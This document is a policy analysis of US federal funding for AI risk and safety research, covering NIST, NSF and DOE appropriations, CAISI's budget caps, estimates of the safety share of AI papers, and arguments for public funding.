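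Courts offer little help in enforcing broad duties. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a program for disabled children because Congress had given the agency a lump sum without requiring that program. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but cannot supervise its general performance. A court might therefore order OSTP to finish the overdue strategic plan if someone could show that the delay had harmed them. It would be much less likely to order NSF to fund more research on AI deception.

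Congress has stronger tools. It can question officials, write instructions into report language, or set aside money for a subject in an appropriations act. A set-aside would make the claim false for that subject and year, because the agency could not lawfully spend the money on anything else.

The claim is therefore right about most future grants on broad topics, but wrong about named products and set-asides. Research already under way also cannot change as quickly as the claim implies.

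### How specific should the law be?

Supporters of flexibility can point out that Congress passed the Act almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and that its research sections do not mention chatbot red-teaming, AI agents or uplift studies. Agencies took up all three without an amendment. The Biden administration used existing statutes to support red-teaming guidelines, and the Trump administration used them to start AI Forge. A detailed list from 2020 might have committed the agencies to problems that soon mattered less. Even the deepfake law stayed relevant only because Congress worded its duties more broadly than its title.

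Another argument for leaving the choice of topics to agencies is that their program managers and expert reviewers can judge better than legislators whether interpretability research is making progress or whether a new attack deserves attention. Congress would also struggle to revise a list of topics every year, because it cannot reliably pass its spending bills on time.

The argument for tighter wording is that broad wording protects a research subject only while the people in office care about it. Research on AI failures can take years, and universities will not hire or train specialists for a field that might lose its funding after the next election. Broad wording also makes a change in priorities hard to see, because NSF could move every new grant on trustworthy AI from detecting deception to improving reliability and still truthfully report that it had met its duty.

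Requiring agencies to spend a minimum share of their AI funding on risk research would encourage relabeling. An agency that had to spend $10 million of its $100 million AI budget on safety could relabel $10 million of existing work on more accurate models and change nothing. Congress could make this harder by adopting the rule from NSF's 2023 safety program, which rejected projects that would improve safety mainly through better general performance. Agencies would still have to judge borderline cases, and some useful work in the "both" class would not count.

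Congress could instead leave the topics open and require the strategic plan to state how much each agency intends to spend on assessing and reducing AI risks, and to explain any topic it drops. Managers could still respond to a new kind of attack, but could not drop a subject unnoticed. The overdue update shows that this requirement would also need a penalty, such as withholding part of OSTP's budget until the plan arrives. Congress would also have to extend the Initiative, because it ends at the start of 2031, which leaves time for perhaps two more plans.

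## What Congress authorizes and what it pays

Unlike the strategic plans, the National AI Initiative Act gives dollar amounts. For each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, it set a ceiling on appropriations to NIST, NSF and DOE for their AI work under the Act. Congress paid for most of that work through large accounts that do not separate AI from other research, so the ceilings are hard to compare with what it paid.

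### The ceilings for 2021 to 2025

The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NIST | NSF | DOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64.0 | 868.0 | 200.0 |
| 2022 | 70.4 | 911.4 | 214.0 |
| 2023 | 77.4 | 957.0 | 229.0 |
| 2024 | 85.2 | 1,004.8 | 245.0 |
| 2025 | 93.7 | 1,055.1 | 262.2 |
| Total | 390.7 | 4,796.3 | 1,150.1 |

Congress seems to have picked a starting amount for each agency and a fixed rate of growth. The ceiling for year *t* is

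ceiling(*t*) = ceiling(2021) × (1 + *g*)^(*t* − 2021)

where *g* is 10% for NIST, 5% for NSF and 7% for DOE. The drafters probably did not estimate what the work would cost in each year.

The three columns total $6.3 billion. NIST has the most specific duties on AI risk, but its share is only 6%. This is weak evidence that Congress cared less about risk, because writing a framework costs far less than running a supercomputer or funding research at hundreds of universities.

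Each ceiling applies to one section of the Act. NSF's ceiling covers research and education but not the AI institutes, which have a separate section that specifies no sum. None of the three ceilings reserves an amount for research on AI risk.

### What Congress provided

NSF and DOE have no directly comparable figure. Congress gave NSF $7.2 billion for research in fiscal year 2026, in an account that also pays for biology, astronomy and polar science. NSF does track its AI work, and the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI among the "NSF-Wide Investments" that cut across its directorates. But a total for AI depends on which grants NSF counts, and it can include the institutes, which the ceiling leaves out. DOE's science money is divided among fields such as computing, fusion and biology, and a single fusion award may pay for both an AI model and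 the experiment that supplies its data.

For NSF as a whole, the CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $17.8 billion in fiscal year 2026, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, or 49%. The act gave NSF many new duties on the assumption that its budget would roughly double. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) complains that authorization bills "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money". Widder is a longtime advocate for NSF, but the figures support him on this point. He also credits the appropriations committees with defending NSF while its standing in the executive branch collapsed. Those committees had much less control over the authorized amounts, which other committees set.

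For AI, the closest comparison between what Congress authorizes and what it funds is at NIST. For fiscal year 2026, Congress asked NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. That is 59% of the $93.7 million it authorized for 2025, the last year with a ceiling. The comparison is inexact because the figures are for different years and NIST could have spent more than the minimum.

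Congress still funded NIST's AI work in 2026, the first year after the ceilings ran out, and the agencies' research duties stayed in force. In 2024, however, supporters of a larger AI budget at NIST could point out that Congress had endorsed up to $85.2 million, and they have no such figure to cite for 2026 or 2027. The CAISI bill would set a ceiling of $20 million a year for one center and leave the rest of NIST's AI work without one. NSF's overall ceilings run out after fiscal year 2027, and Widder wants Congress to renew the agency's authorization before then.

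### NIST's AI money from 2024 to 2026

| Fiscal year | All of NIST | Research account | Instruction on the AI center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,460 million | $1,080 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $1,157 million | $857 million | None |
| 2026 | $1,847 million | $1,249 million | Up to $10 million |

The 2024 amount was for setting up the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. For 2025, Congress passed a full-year stopgap spending law without report language, so it set no new amount for NIST to spend on AI or the institute. NIST could still fund both from its research account, in whatever amounts its managers chose.

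NIST's laboratories were affected less than the swings in the first two columns suggest. Part of the money in 2024 and 2026 was for earmarks, which are projects that members of Congress request for named local institutions such as universities. The Congressional Research Service (2026) attributed the reductions in the 2025 stopgap, which covered NIST and other agencies, to the removal of earmarks. The one-fifth cut to NIST's budget in 2025 therefore had little direct effect on its own scientists, and much of the 2026 increase did not go to them.

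The explanatory statement for 2026, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's continuing work on AI research and measurement science. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding the work through CAISI.

The first phrase sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI spending, and the second sets a maximum of $10 million for the center. NIST could have followed the instruction by spending $55 million on AI with $10 million of it at the center, $80 million with $2 million at the center, or $55 million with nothing at the center. The widely repeated claim that Congress gave CAISI $10 million is therefore too strong, because Congress only permitted NIST to spend up to that much there.

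The two phrases are easy to confuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the act for allotting "up to" $55 million to NIST's AI research, but the act made that amount a minimum. If it had been a maximum, NIST could have complied by spending $5 million on AI.

The $55 million floor is in the statement, not the act, so it is report language, but Congress gave it some practical support. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies had to send the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days, by March 9, 2026, and needed the committees' approval before cutting or redirecting money for any listed program. If NIST had planned to spend only $30 million on AI, the committees would have learned of it in March and could have objected before most of the money was spent.

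The floor is 4.4% of NIST's research account, and the center's maximum is 0.8%. In its 2020 estimate for the deepfake law, CBO put the average cost of a NIST employee at $175,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 57 people and leave nothing for computing. AI specialists cost more, and an uplift study or a long test of a hacking agent can also be expensive.

At a House hearing in January 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios told Obernolte, "I think CAISI can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported. Nine days later, the president signed the act with the $10 million cap.

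The same act gave NSF $30 million for the National AI Research Resource pilot. Congress also told NSF to distribute its money equitably among its basic research directorates and its technology directorate. That instruction gives computer science some protection as a field but doesn't protect any subject within it, so NSF could comply without making any new awards on AI risk.

### The proposals for fiscal year 2027

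Congress had not settled any of these amounts for fiscal year 2027 by early December 2026, more than two months into the year.

| Stage | All of NIST | NIST research account | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, for comparison | $1,847 million | $1,249 million | $8.75 billion |
| President's request, April | $854 million | $729 million | About $4.0 billion |
| House committee's bill, May | $1,300 million | $1,000 million | About $7.0 billion |
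| Senate committee's draft, November | About $1,100 million | Not given in the committee's summary | $8.8 billion |

The administration asked Congress to cut NIST by 54% and NSF by 55%, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST's research account, which pays for CAISI, would fall by 42%. The administration has made AI a research priority and could still protect AI work within the smaller account. But keeping the same $55 million for that work would take 7.5% of the account instead of 4.4%, so other laboratories would bear more of the cut.

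The request matters less than its size suggests, because Congress rejected similar cuts for 2026. The administration had asked for $325 million less for NIST than in 2025. A House subcommittee instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, to $1.28 billion, MeriTalk reported. The final act provided $1.85 billion.

The House bill would provide nearly the same amount for NIST's own researchers as the president's request. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide $1 billion for NIST's research account, much more than the president requested, but it reserves $274.6 million of that for earmarks and forbids NIST to use the money for anything else. The remaining $725 million, a figure that House Appropriations Committee Democrats also give, is $4 million less than the president requested and 15% less than in 2025, when the account had no earmarks.

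The bill's paragraph on NIST research contains no amount for AI or for CAISI. In 2026 Congress put both amounts in the explanatory statement, and it could do so again. House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft on November 12, six months after the House committee reported its bill. The committee marked the text "in preparation for markup", and the cover still has a June date with the day left blank. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the amounts for NSF and for NASA's science programs as modest increases.

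NIST would do worse. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the whole agency at $1.1 billion, about 40% below 2026. The summary does not divide the money among research, manufacturing programs and buildings, so it's hard to tell whether NIST's scientists would do better under the Senate draft than under the House bill. The House bill would provide about $1.03 billion for all of NIST, excluding its research earmarks.

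The summary lists AI among several fields, such as quantum information science and advanced manufacturing, in which NSF and NIST are to keep the country at the forefront. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the overall aim of research in these fields as enhancing American competitiveness. That aim is so broad that it favors capability research at least as much as research on risk.

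The 2027 request would keep the budget of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) at $8 million, the same as in 2025 and 2026, according to the charter for a July hearing of the House Science Committee (2026). OSTP has to produce the overdue AI strategic plan from that budget.

Congress has not agreed on a regular appropriations act, so a continuing resolution funds the agencies through December 11, 2026. Such resolutions normally continue the previous year's rate of spending. The period from October 1 to December 11 is 72 days, about a fifth of a year. If NIST kept to last year's division, the AI floor for the period would be about $11 million and the center's cap about $2 million.

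Congress could then pass a regular appropriations act, extend the stopgap or let the agencies close. An extension through September would probably keep NIST near its 2026 total and spare it the cuts in all three proposals. As in 2025, it would come without new report language, so the appropriations committees would have a weaker basis for directing how much of the money goes to AI.

The chambers have to settle the wording of the appropriation as well as the amount. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* argues that, without stronger protective language, the administration could delay or redirect research funds that Congress has approved. The foundation campaigns for science funding, but its concern applies directly to CAISI. If the only instruction is to spend "up to" a certain amount on the center, NIST could spend a large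 appropriation without giving it anything.

### Money outside the yearly bills

Congress can also appropriate money through a reconciliation law, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The one it enacted in July 2025 gave DOE $150 million for AI, available until September 30, 2026. The national laboratories were to work with companies to prepare scientific data for training AI models, and to start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering.

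Both tasks are capability research under the sorting rule. Self-improving AI also raises some concern among safety researchers because it may be harder to predict or control, but Congress assigned none of the $150 million to studying that problem.

The sum was nearly three times NIST's AI floor for 2026 and 15 times the most that CAISI could receive under it. It also had a firmer legal basis. Congress wrote the amount and purpose into the law, so DOE could not spend the money on something else, whereas NIST's $55 million appears only in report language.

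However, DOE had only about 15 months to commit the money, which was long enough to pay for a data set or start a project but too short to support a permanent research group. Any later work on the same models has to compete for money in DOE's regular budget, which includes funding for the Genesis Mission.

In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in government-backed science, more than it had requested for all of NSF in 2027. On the same occasion, Kratsios told lawmakers that total federal research funding was set to decline that year (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

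The administration needs money from Congress to keep its $5 billion pledge. It can direct funds that Congress has already provided for broad research purposes, or it can ask for more. If total research funding falls, as Kratsios expects, much of the $5 billion will have to come from other research. A chemistry grant might count toward the pledge because the team uses an AI model. The pledge would then change how scientists work more than what they study. The spending would add to research on AI risk only if some of the projects also examined how the models fail.

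### How late and uneven money affects research

Fiscal year 2026 began with a six-week shutdown, followed by stopgap funding that lasted until late January. NIST's spending plan was not due until March 9, when less than seven months of the fiscal year remained.

If CAISI waited for that plan before advertising for a biological risk specialist, and recruitment took 100 days, the specialist would start in mid-June. By then the president had proposed a 42% cut to the account that pays the salary, and the House committee had approved a bill with no figure for the center. A careful manager might offer a short contract instead of a permanent job, and a candidate with an offer from an AI company might reasonably turn it down.

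Other agencies have reported this kind of delay. In 2009 GAO examined how six agencies, none of them NIST, NSF or DOE, had managed under stopgap funding. All six reported inefficiencies, most often delays in hiring and other activities, and repeated work such as issuing several short contracts instead of one long one. No study seems to have measured the effect on AI risk research. CAISI's recruitment problems also have other causes, such as its low pay compared with industry.

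NIST's research funds normally stay available until the agency has spent them, and the House bill for 2027 would keep that rule. NSF's research funds usually stay available for two years. Late funding therefore seldom forces either agency to return money or rush out weak awards in September. It mainly delays new work, and uncertainty about the following year's funding can delay it further.

When Congress cuts a program's budget, funding for new research can fall by a larger percentage than the budget does. NSF can pay for a grant in full at the start or in yearly installments, which commit part of later budgets. Suppose a program has $100 million a year and has committed $60 million of it to existing grants, leaving $40 million for new ones. If Congress cuts the program by 20%, the existing grants still need $60 million, so only $20 million remains for new grants, a cut of 50%. If Congress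 cuts the program by 55%, it has $45 million, which is too little to cover the existing grants.

This arithmetic particularly disadvantages new fields. Research on AI agents or on models that deceive their users has few older grants, so most of its money has to come from new awards, while an established program in robotics or machine learning would have more installments already promised. NSF could compensate by giving AI risk research a larger share of the remaining money, but Congress has not asked it to.

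## How much of the research is about risk

No agency publishes the share of federal AI research money that goes to risk research. Outside researchers have made partial estimates by reading grant abstracts and counting papers, but their results depend heavily on what they count as risk research.

### The official totals

NITRD's May 2026 supplement to the president's budget lists agencies' spending in an AI category. It separately lists their spending on AI work that they reported under eleven other categories, such as robotics, cybersecurity and data management. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

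| Fiscal year | Status | AI category | AI work in other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025 | Estimated | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026 | Requested | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The last row shows the president's request, not what Congress enacted, so it is not evidence that federal AI research fell by a third. The administration requested only about $3.9 billion for NSF as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. NSF is the largest contributor to the AI category, and its AI spending in 2026 was probably well above the $412 million in the request.

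Earlier requests were poor guides too. NITRD's budget page lists a request of $1,954.5 million for the AI category in fiscal year 2025, and the latest estimate for that year is 21% higher. Enacted money can also be slow to reach researchers. At a July 2026 hearing, lawmakers asked OSTP director Michael Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in stalled NSF grants, Scientific American reported.

The totals are also incomplete because they exclude classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ noted of the previous edition. The NSA and IARPA take part in NITRD, but the tables have no row for either, so the NSA's classified tests of new models do not appear. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with national competition in technology, had broader trouble tracking federal AI research funding, which it blamed on a lack of standardized, timely and accurate reporting (SCSP, 2024).

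None of the twelve categories is for risk research. NITRD's notes put security problems unique to AI, such as ways to exploit flaws in a system's goals, in the same AI category as machine vision and chips designed for neural networks. General cybersecurity and robots have their own categories, so a project on keeping delivery robots from hitting people could be counted in the robotics total, and nobody could find it without reading the award.

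### What NIST's 2 percent shows

Readers might use NIST's share of the AI category in place of the missing figure for risk research, because NIST has the most specific duties on AI risk. The estimates for fiscal year 2025 are below.

| Agency | AI category, millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 549.4 | 23% |
| Defense Department, without DARPA | 429.9 | 18% |
| DOE, without NNSA | 401.1 | 17% |
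| DARPA | 323.9 | 14% |
| National Institutes of Health | 289.2 | 12% |
| Department of Agriculture | 102.0 | 4% |
| NNSA | 79.9 | 3% |
| NIST | 47.1 | 2% |
| All others | 134.9 | 6% |

Some of NIST's $47.1 million pays for capability research, such as measurements for AI chips, so the government-wide share spent on risk research could be lower than NIST's 2%. If half of NIST's money went to risk and other agencies spent very little on it, the share could be close to 1%.

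The actual amount could also be higher. NSF funds an institute on trustworthy AI, DARPA runs AI Forge, and NNSA helped build a safeguard against nuclear misuse. If NSF spent a tenth of its AI money on risk, that would be $55 million, more than NIST's whole amount.

The percentage can also change without any change in the work. The 2026 request raises NIST's amount only slightly, to $47.8 million, but NIST's share jumps to 2.6% because the request cuts funding for the other agencies.

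CAISI's budget is a narrower measure. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the center's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. The $15 million is more than the $10 million Congress allowed for the center in 2026, so it may cover a different year or include other money. Either amount is less than 1% of the AI category, but CAISI does only part of the government's risk research.

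### How the overlap changes the answer

A better estimate requires someone to look at individual awards and decide what each one is for. The hardest decision is what to do with research in the "both" class. Suppose an agency makes five awards:

| Award | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden backdoors | $1 million | Assessment |
| Interpretability tools | $2 million | Both |
| Self-driving in snow | $1 million | Both |
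| Faster training methods | $4 million | Capability |
| AI for drug discovery | $2 million | Capability |

If *R* is the money for risk research alone, *B* the money for "both", *T* the total and *w* the weight given to "both", the share of risk research is

(*R* + *w* × *B*) / *T*

If none of the "both" money is counted as risk research (*w* = 0), only the backdoor award counts and the share is 10%. The share rises to 25% if half of that money is counted and 40% if all of it is (*w* = 1). Counting awards instead of dollars gives 20% at *w* = 0 and 60% at *w* = 1.

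All these figures describe the same portfolio, so an advocate for more safety funding can truthfully cite 10% and an agency defending its record 60%. An estimate is therefore hard to use unless its author reports the overlap separately.

### Reading NSF's award abstracts

The most useful estimate for a federal agency comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which covers NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018–2022. The analysts searched NSF's public database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found about 1,000 awards a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, discarded awards that were not about AI and sorted the rest by main purpose.

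Analysts estimated that about 10–15% of the AI money each year went to projects focused mainly on trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Research on protecting privacy grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, but the analysts could not determine why. About 18% of the money over the five years went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI.

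The sorting rule would produce a wider range from the same awards. Interpretability and much of robustness normally count as "both". If all the work in those two groups were left out as "both", only about 2–7% of the money would remain. That is probably too low, because resisting deliberate attacks is mitigation. Counting every project with a partial focus gives 18%.

The sample is also small. Suppose 60 of a year's 100 awards concerned AI and 12% of those were on trustworthy AI. By the formula used earlier for benchmark scores, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4% to 20%. Funding estimates are even less certain, because one large award can change the total. The apparent growth in privacy research could come from a handful of grants.

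The abstracts also have limits, because an applicant may mention safety to please reviewers or omit a safety experiment described in the full proposal. The analysts said their results were neither exact nor conclusive and warned that sorting the awards involved many judgment calls.

The study ends before Safe Learning-Enabled Systems made its first grants and before the 2025 terminations, but it allows a rough calculation. If 10–15% of NSF's AI money in fiscal year 2025 went to trustworthy AI, that would be $55–82 million. Adding anywhere from none to all of NIST's $47.1 million gives $55–130 million, or about 2–5% of the AI category. This leaves out the other agencies, which have three-quarters of the money.

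Applying NSF's percentage to the other agencies would not fill that gap. Even at universities, NSF supplies only about a quarter of federal support for AI research. DOE and the military fund different work, and there appears to be no similar count for either.

### Counting solicitations

A second method is to read agencies' calls for proposals instead of the resulting awards. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunities that civilian agencies published from 2009 to 2024. They searched the full texts for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "reinforcement learning", read the 633 matches, and kept the 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it.

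Bateyko and Levy examined whether agencies set conditions on grantees' use of AI, and found only nine programs with AI-specific conditions or criteria for judging applications. They did not measure risk research, but their method could help do so, because a funding notice describes what the agency wants before applicants choose their words. They also found AI grants that federal spending records did not identify as such.

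Estimating the share of research that is about risk would require sorting the 407 notices by purpose and matching them with awards. Without the award amounts, a $20 million program would count as much as a $200 million one. The estimate would still miss AI research funded under general computing notices, and the data set leaves out the defense and intelligence agencies.

### Tracing papers to their funders

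Researchers usually thank their funders in published papers, so a third method starts with papers on AI risk and identifies the grants behind them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on an effective altruism forum, applied this method to safety papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organizations and funders, then used a language model to check whether each match was a real connection.

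About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection. Open Philanthropy appeared in 120, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The post includes no figures for NSF or any other federal agency, but searching for grant numbers with the same method could produce them.

Acknowledgments show that a grant supported a paper, but not how much it paid. A paper may list four grants, and a failed project may produce no paper. The researchers also estimated that they had missed around 10% of the connections to organizations. The method would be most useful for checking the other two, for example whether grants with "safe" in the title led to research on safety.

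### Safety's share of published papers

Most of the recent estimates cover research from all funders and many countries, so they show how much risk research is available to build on, but not what the federal government pays for.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse, misalignment and loss of control. The forum post used a similar definition for 55,794 papers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, used a much broader definition and covered AI research in a very large collection of academic articles. An earlier Georgetown study, described in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, gave a separate figure for American authors.

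| Source | Research covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Semafor | 172,621 papers by American authors, 2017–2021 | 5% |

ETO uses the broadest definition but reports the lowest share, probably because its total includes applied AI papers from many fields, and those papers rarely discuss safety. Its data also end in 2023, just before the fastest growth at the conferences. The percentages are fairly easy to reconcile once the definitions and totals are clear, but they are not interchangeable.

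The choice of definition can change the share of papers counted as risk research as much as several years of growth can. Silva and Oduro put discrimination and privacy in a separate class, ethics, which made up 6.0% of papers in 2025. Under the sorting rule, research on those harms is also risk research, and adding it would raise the share to about 12%. Leaving ethics out and also removing work on interpreting models, which made up nearly a third of the safety papers that year, would lower the share to about 4%.

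Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow definition because AI companies use it in their safety policies, but they also object that it treats catastrophes as safety problems and racial harm as mere bias. None of the 2,182 safety papers they identified named Black communities. They acknowledge that results like this come partly from their decision to class most research on bias as ethics, so they also checked the words that papers used for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms.

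Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which selected papers with a list of keywords and then a language model. Of the 1,882 matched papers that the earlier study classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Much of the disagreement comes from robustness, which *Mind the Gap!* counted as safety.

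Both narrow counts found very little research on some of the dangers that worry Congress most. Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. There is more such research than this, because the count excluded company reports, workshops and preprints, where much of it appears.

A topic's share of papers can also differ from its share of spending. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) notes that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Uplift studies are at the expensive end of that range. If a funder paid for 99 computational papers at $1,000 each and one human study at $200,000, the human study would be 1% of the papers and about two-thirds of the spending.

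No public estimate from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover all U.S. federal spending on AI risk research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 analysis of the field's funding, suggests that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but it groups NSF with public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union. It attributes only about $1 million in grants to interpretability. The NSF abstracts imply that NSF alone spent several times that on interpretability in a typical year, so the analysis probably missed many ordinary university grants.

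### Risk research as a public good

Even a perfect count would not settle how much the government should spend. The main argument for spending more is that knowledge about AI risk is a public good, which people can benefit from without paying for it. The argument has four premises:

1. Findings about how AI fails help many people who did not pay for them.
2. Companies therefore do less of this research than would be worthwhile.
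3. Federal agencies can identify and fund the missing work.
4. The missing work is worth more than whatever else the money would buy.

The claim about shared benefits holds for a method of detecting backdoors, because any developer could use the method. It is weaker for a fault in one company's billing chatbot, because the company can find and fix the fault for its own customers.

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Companies have good reason to fix failures that drive away customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as car crashes. Companies are more likely to neglect basic research on unexpected abilities in new models, defenses against theft by foreign governments, and failures that arise when many AI agents interact, where it may be unclear who is liable.

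There is some evidence that AI researchers neglect risk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. Since the academic share is also low, paying universities to do more AI research would not close the gap unless the funder also asked for this kind of work.

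It is less certain that agencies can choose and manage the research well. Kraprayoon concedes that universities, startups and AI companies have much of the expertise, and proposes a consortium led by DARPA and NSF to draw on it. The two agencies announced a similar program, AI Forge, a year later. The awards from NSF's earlier safety program are also encouraging, though their effect on risk is unknown.

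The last premise is about value for money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from what people are willing to pay to avoid a risk of death. This implies that avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger comes within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified. In most of the scenarios he modeled, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations.

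With U.S. GDP at roughly $30 trillion, 1% would be $300 billion a year, about 70 times the federal total for all AI research in 2025. Jones's estimate depends on how large the risk is and how much spending reduces it. If research could not lower the risk at all, the right amount would be zero. The estimate also covers mitigation in general, which could include better security or slower deployment, and a small research field could not use $300 billion well. His calculation is a good reason to doubt that tens of millions is enough if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but it does not show how much NSF should spend.

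Kraprayoon suggests moving 5–10% of existing AI research funds to security and assurance, which would be $118–236 million for the AI category in 2025. Agencies could do this without new money or powers, but Kraprayoon does not calculate the best amount. Here too, agencies could relabel existing work to meet the target unless someone first measured the current share.

### Can AI companies do it instead?

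Skeptics of federal funding point out that AI companies have the most advanced models, many of the best researchers and far more money than NIST. The companies also publish safety research. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers in the forum post's count, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51.

This reply is strong for some subjects. An outside team cannot study the training of an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, which a federal grant does not provide. But much risk research does not need the largest models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) makes this point about interpretability, which also suits academics because it leads to publishable papers. A university can run an uplift study with a publicly available model if someone pays for the participants and the laboratory.

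Research funded by a company is also not independent of that company. This is a stronger reason to publicly fund risk assessment than mitigation, because developers have to build the safeguards into their own products anyway.

Outsiders also can't tell how hard the companies are working on safety. In a discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a commenter said that the companies rarely publish work that improves their best models. Counting papers would therefore exaggerate safety's share of their work, perhaps by a lot.

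Private donations weaken the case for federal money somewhat. The *AI safety funder bulletin* cites one funder's plan to donate $100 million in 2026, ten times the limit for CAISI, though some of that may go to causes other than AI safety. Donors can fund work quickly, but they can also withdraw at short notice, and they cannot give researchers access to classified weapons data.

### National competition

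Another view is that federal money should go to capability research because the United States has to stay ahead of China. Bateyko and Levy recount that in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed doubling civilian AI research spending each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, a figure a Senate working group later endorsed. The 2026 request was less than a tenth of that, even with defense research included. In *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*, Dahlkamp (2026) links the $5 billion pledge of July 2026 to DOE's Genesis Mission. The pledge is larger than the federal AI total for 2025, although the two sums may cover different periods and kinds of work.

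The argument holds only if leadership in AI matters for national security, federal capability research adds something that companies would not do anyway, and spending on risk slows that research down. The Federation of American Scientists observes that private investment in AI already exceeds public investment. Another federal grant for faster chatbots would probably add little. The case for federal funding is stronger for AI in fusion, agriculture or basic mathematics, where companies may see little profit.

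Capability research would also lose little funding at the levels under discussion, since moving 5% of the AI category would leave 95% of it in place. Some risk research would help with competition too, because the military needs reliable systems, but that argument hardly applies to work on discrimination or misinformation.

### Can the government fund safety separately?

Some researchers doubt that the money can be divided between safety and capability. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of published research, treats AI safety as an extension of ordinary safety engineering, in which building a safe system largely means making it perform consistently and accurately in varied conditions. On this view, a grant that makes a medical AI system more reliable improves both its safety and its capability, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the money went to each.

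This holds for much of the "both" class, but not for a study of whether a chatbot helps novices grow a pathogen, or for a tool that finds backdoors. Neither improves a model's performance, and an agency can fund either on its own. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program also kept risk research separate from work that improves performance in most of its awards.

For work that does overlap, agencies could ask grantees to report what changed instead of arguing about how to label the work. A team improving a medical system could report its overall accuracy and, separately, how often it gave a dangerous answer with high confidence. If accuracy rose while the number of those dangerous answers stayed the same, the project would have improved capability without the expected safety benefit. NSF could collect these results through the reports that grantees already file, though the measures would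 differ too much between fields to be added into a single federal total.

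## How the research is reported on and audited

Congress included several checks on federal AI research in the National AI Initiative Act. Most track what agencies spend and work on. Only one body, an advisory committee, has to review whether the Initiative has met its goals, and as of July 2026 it had no meetings scheduled.

### The checks in the Act

The main reporting duty is in the U.S. Code's *Coordination by Interagency Committee*. The interagency committee on AI, which OSTP leads, must send Congress a yearly report. The report must summarize the AI budget for that fiscal year and the one before, break down spending by agency, and describe the AI research institutes. It does not have to separate risk research from other AI work or include results.

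| Check | Deadline | Who receives it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending report | 90 days after the president's budget request | 15 congressional committees | Fiscal year 2025 edition about five months late; 2026 edition at least nine |
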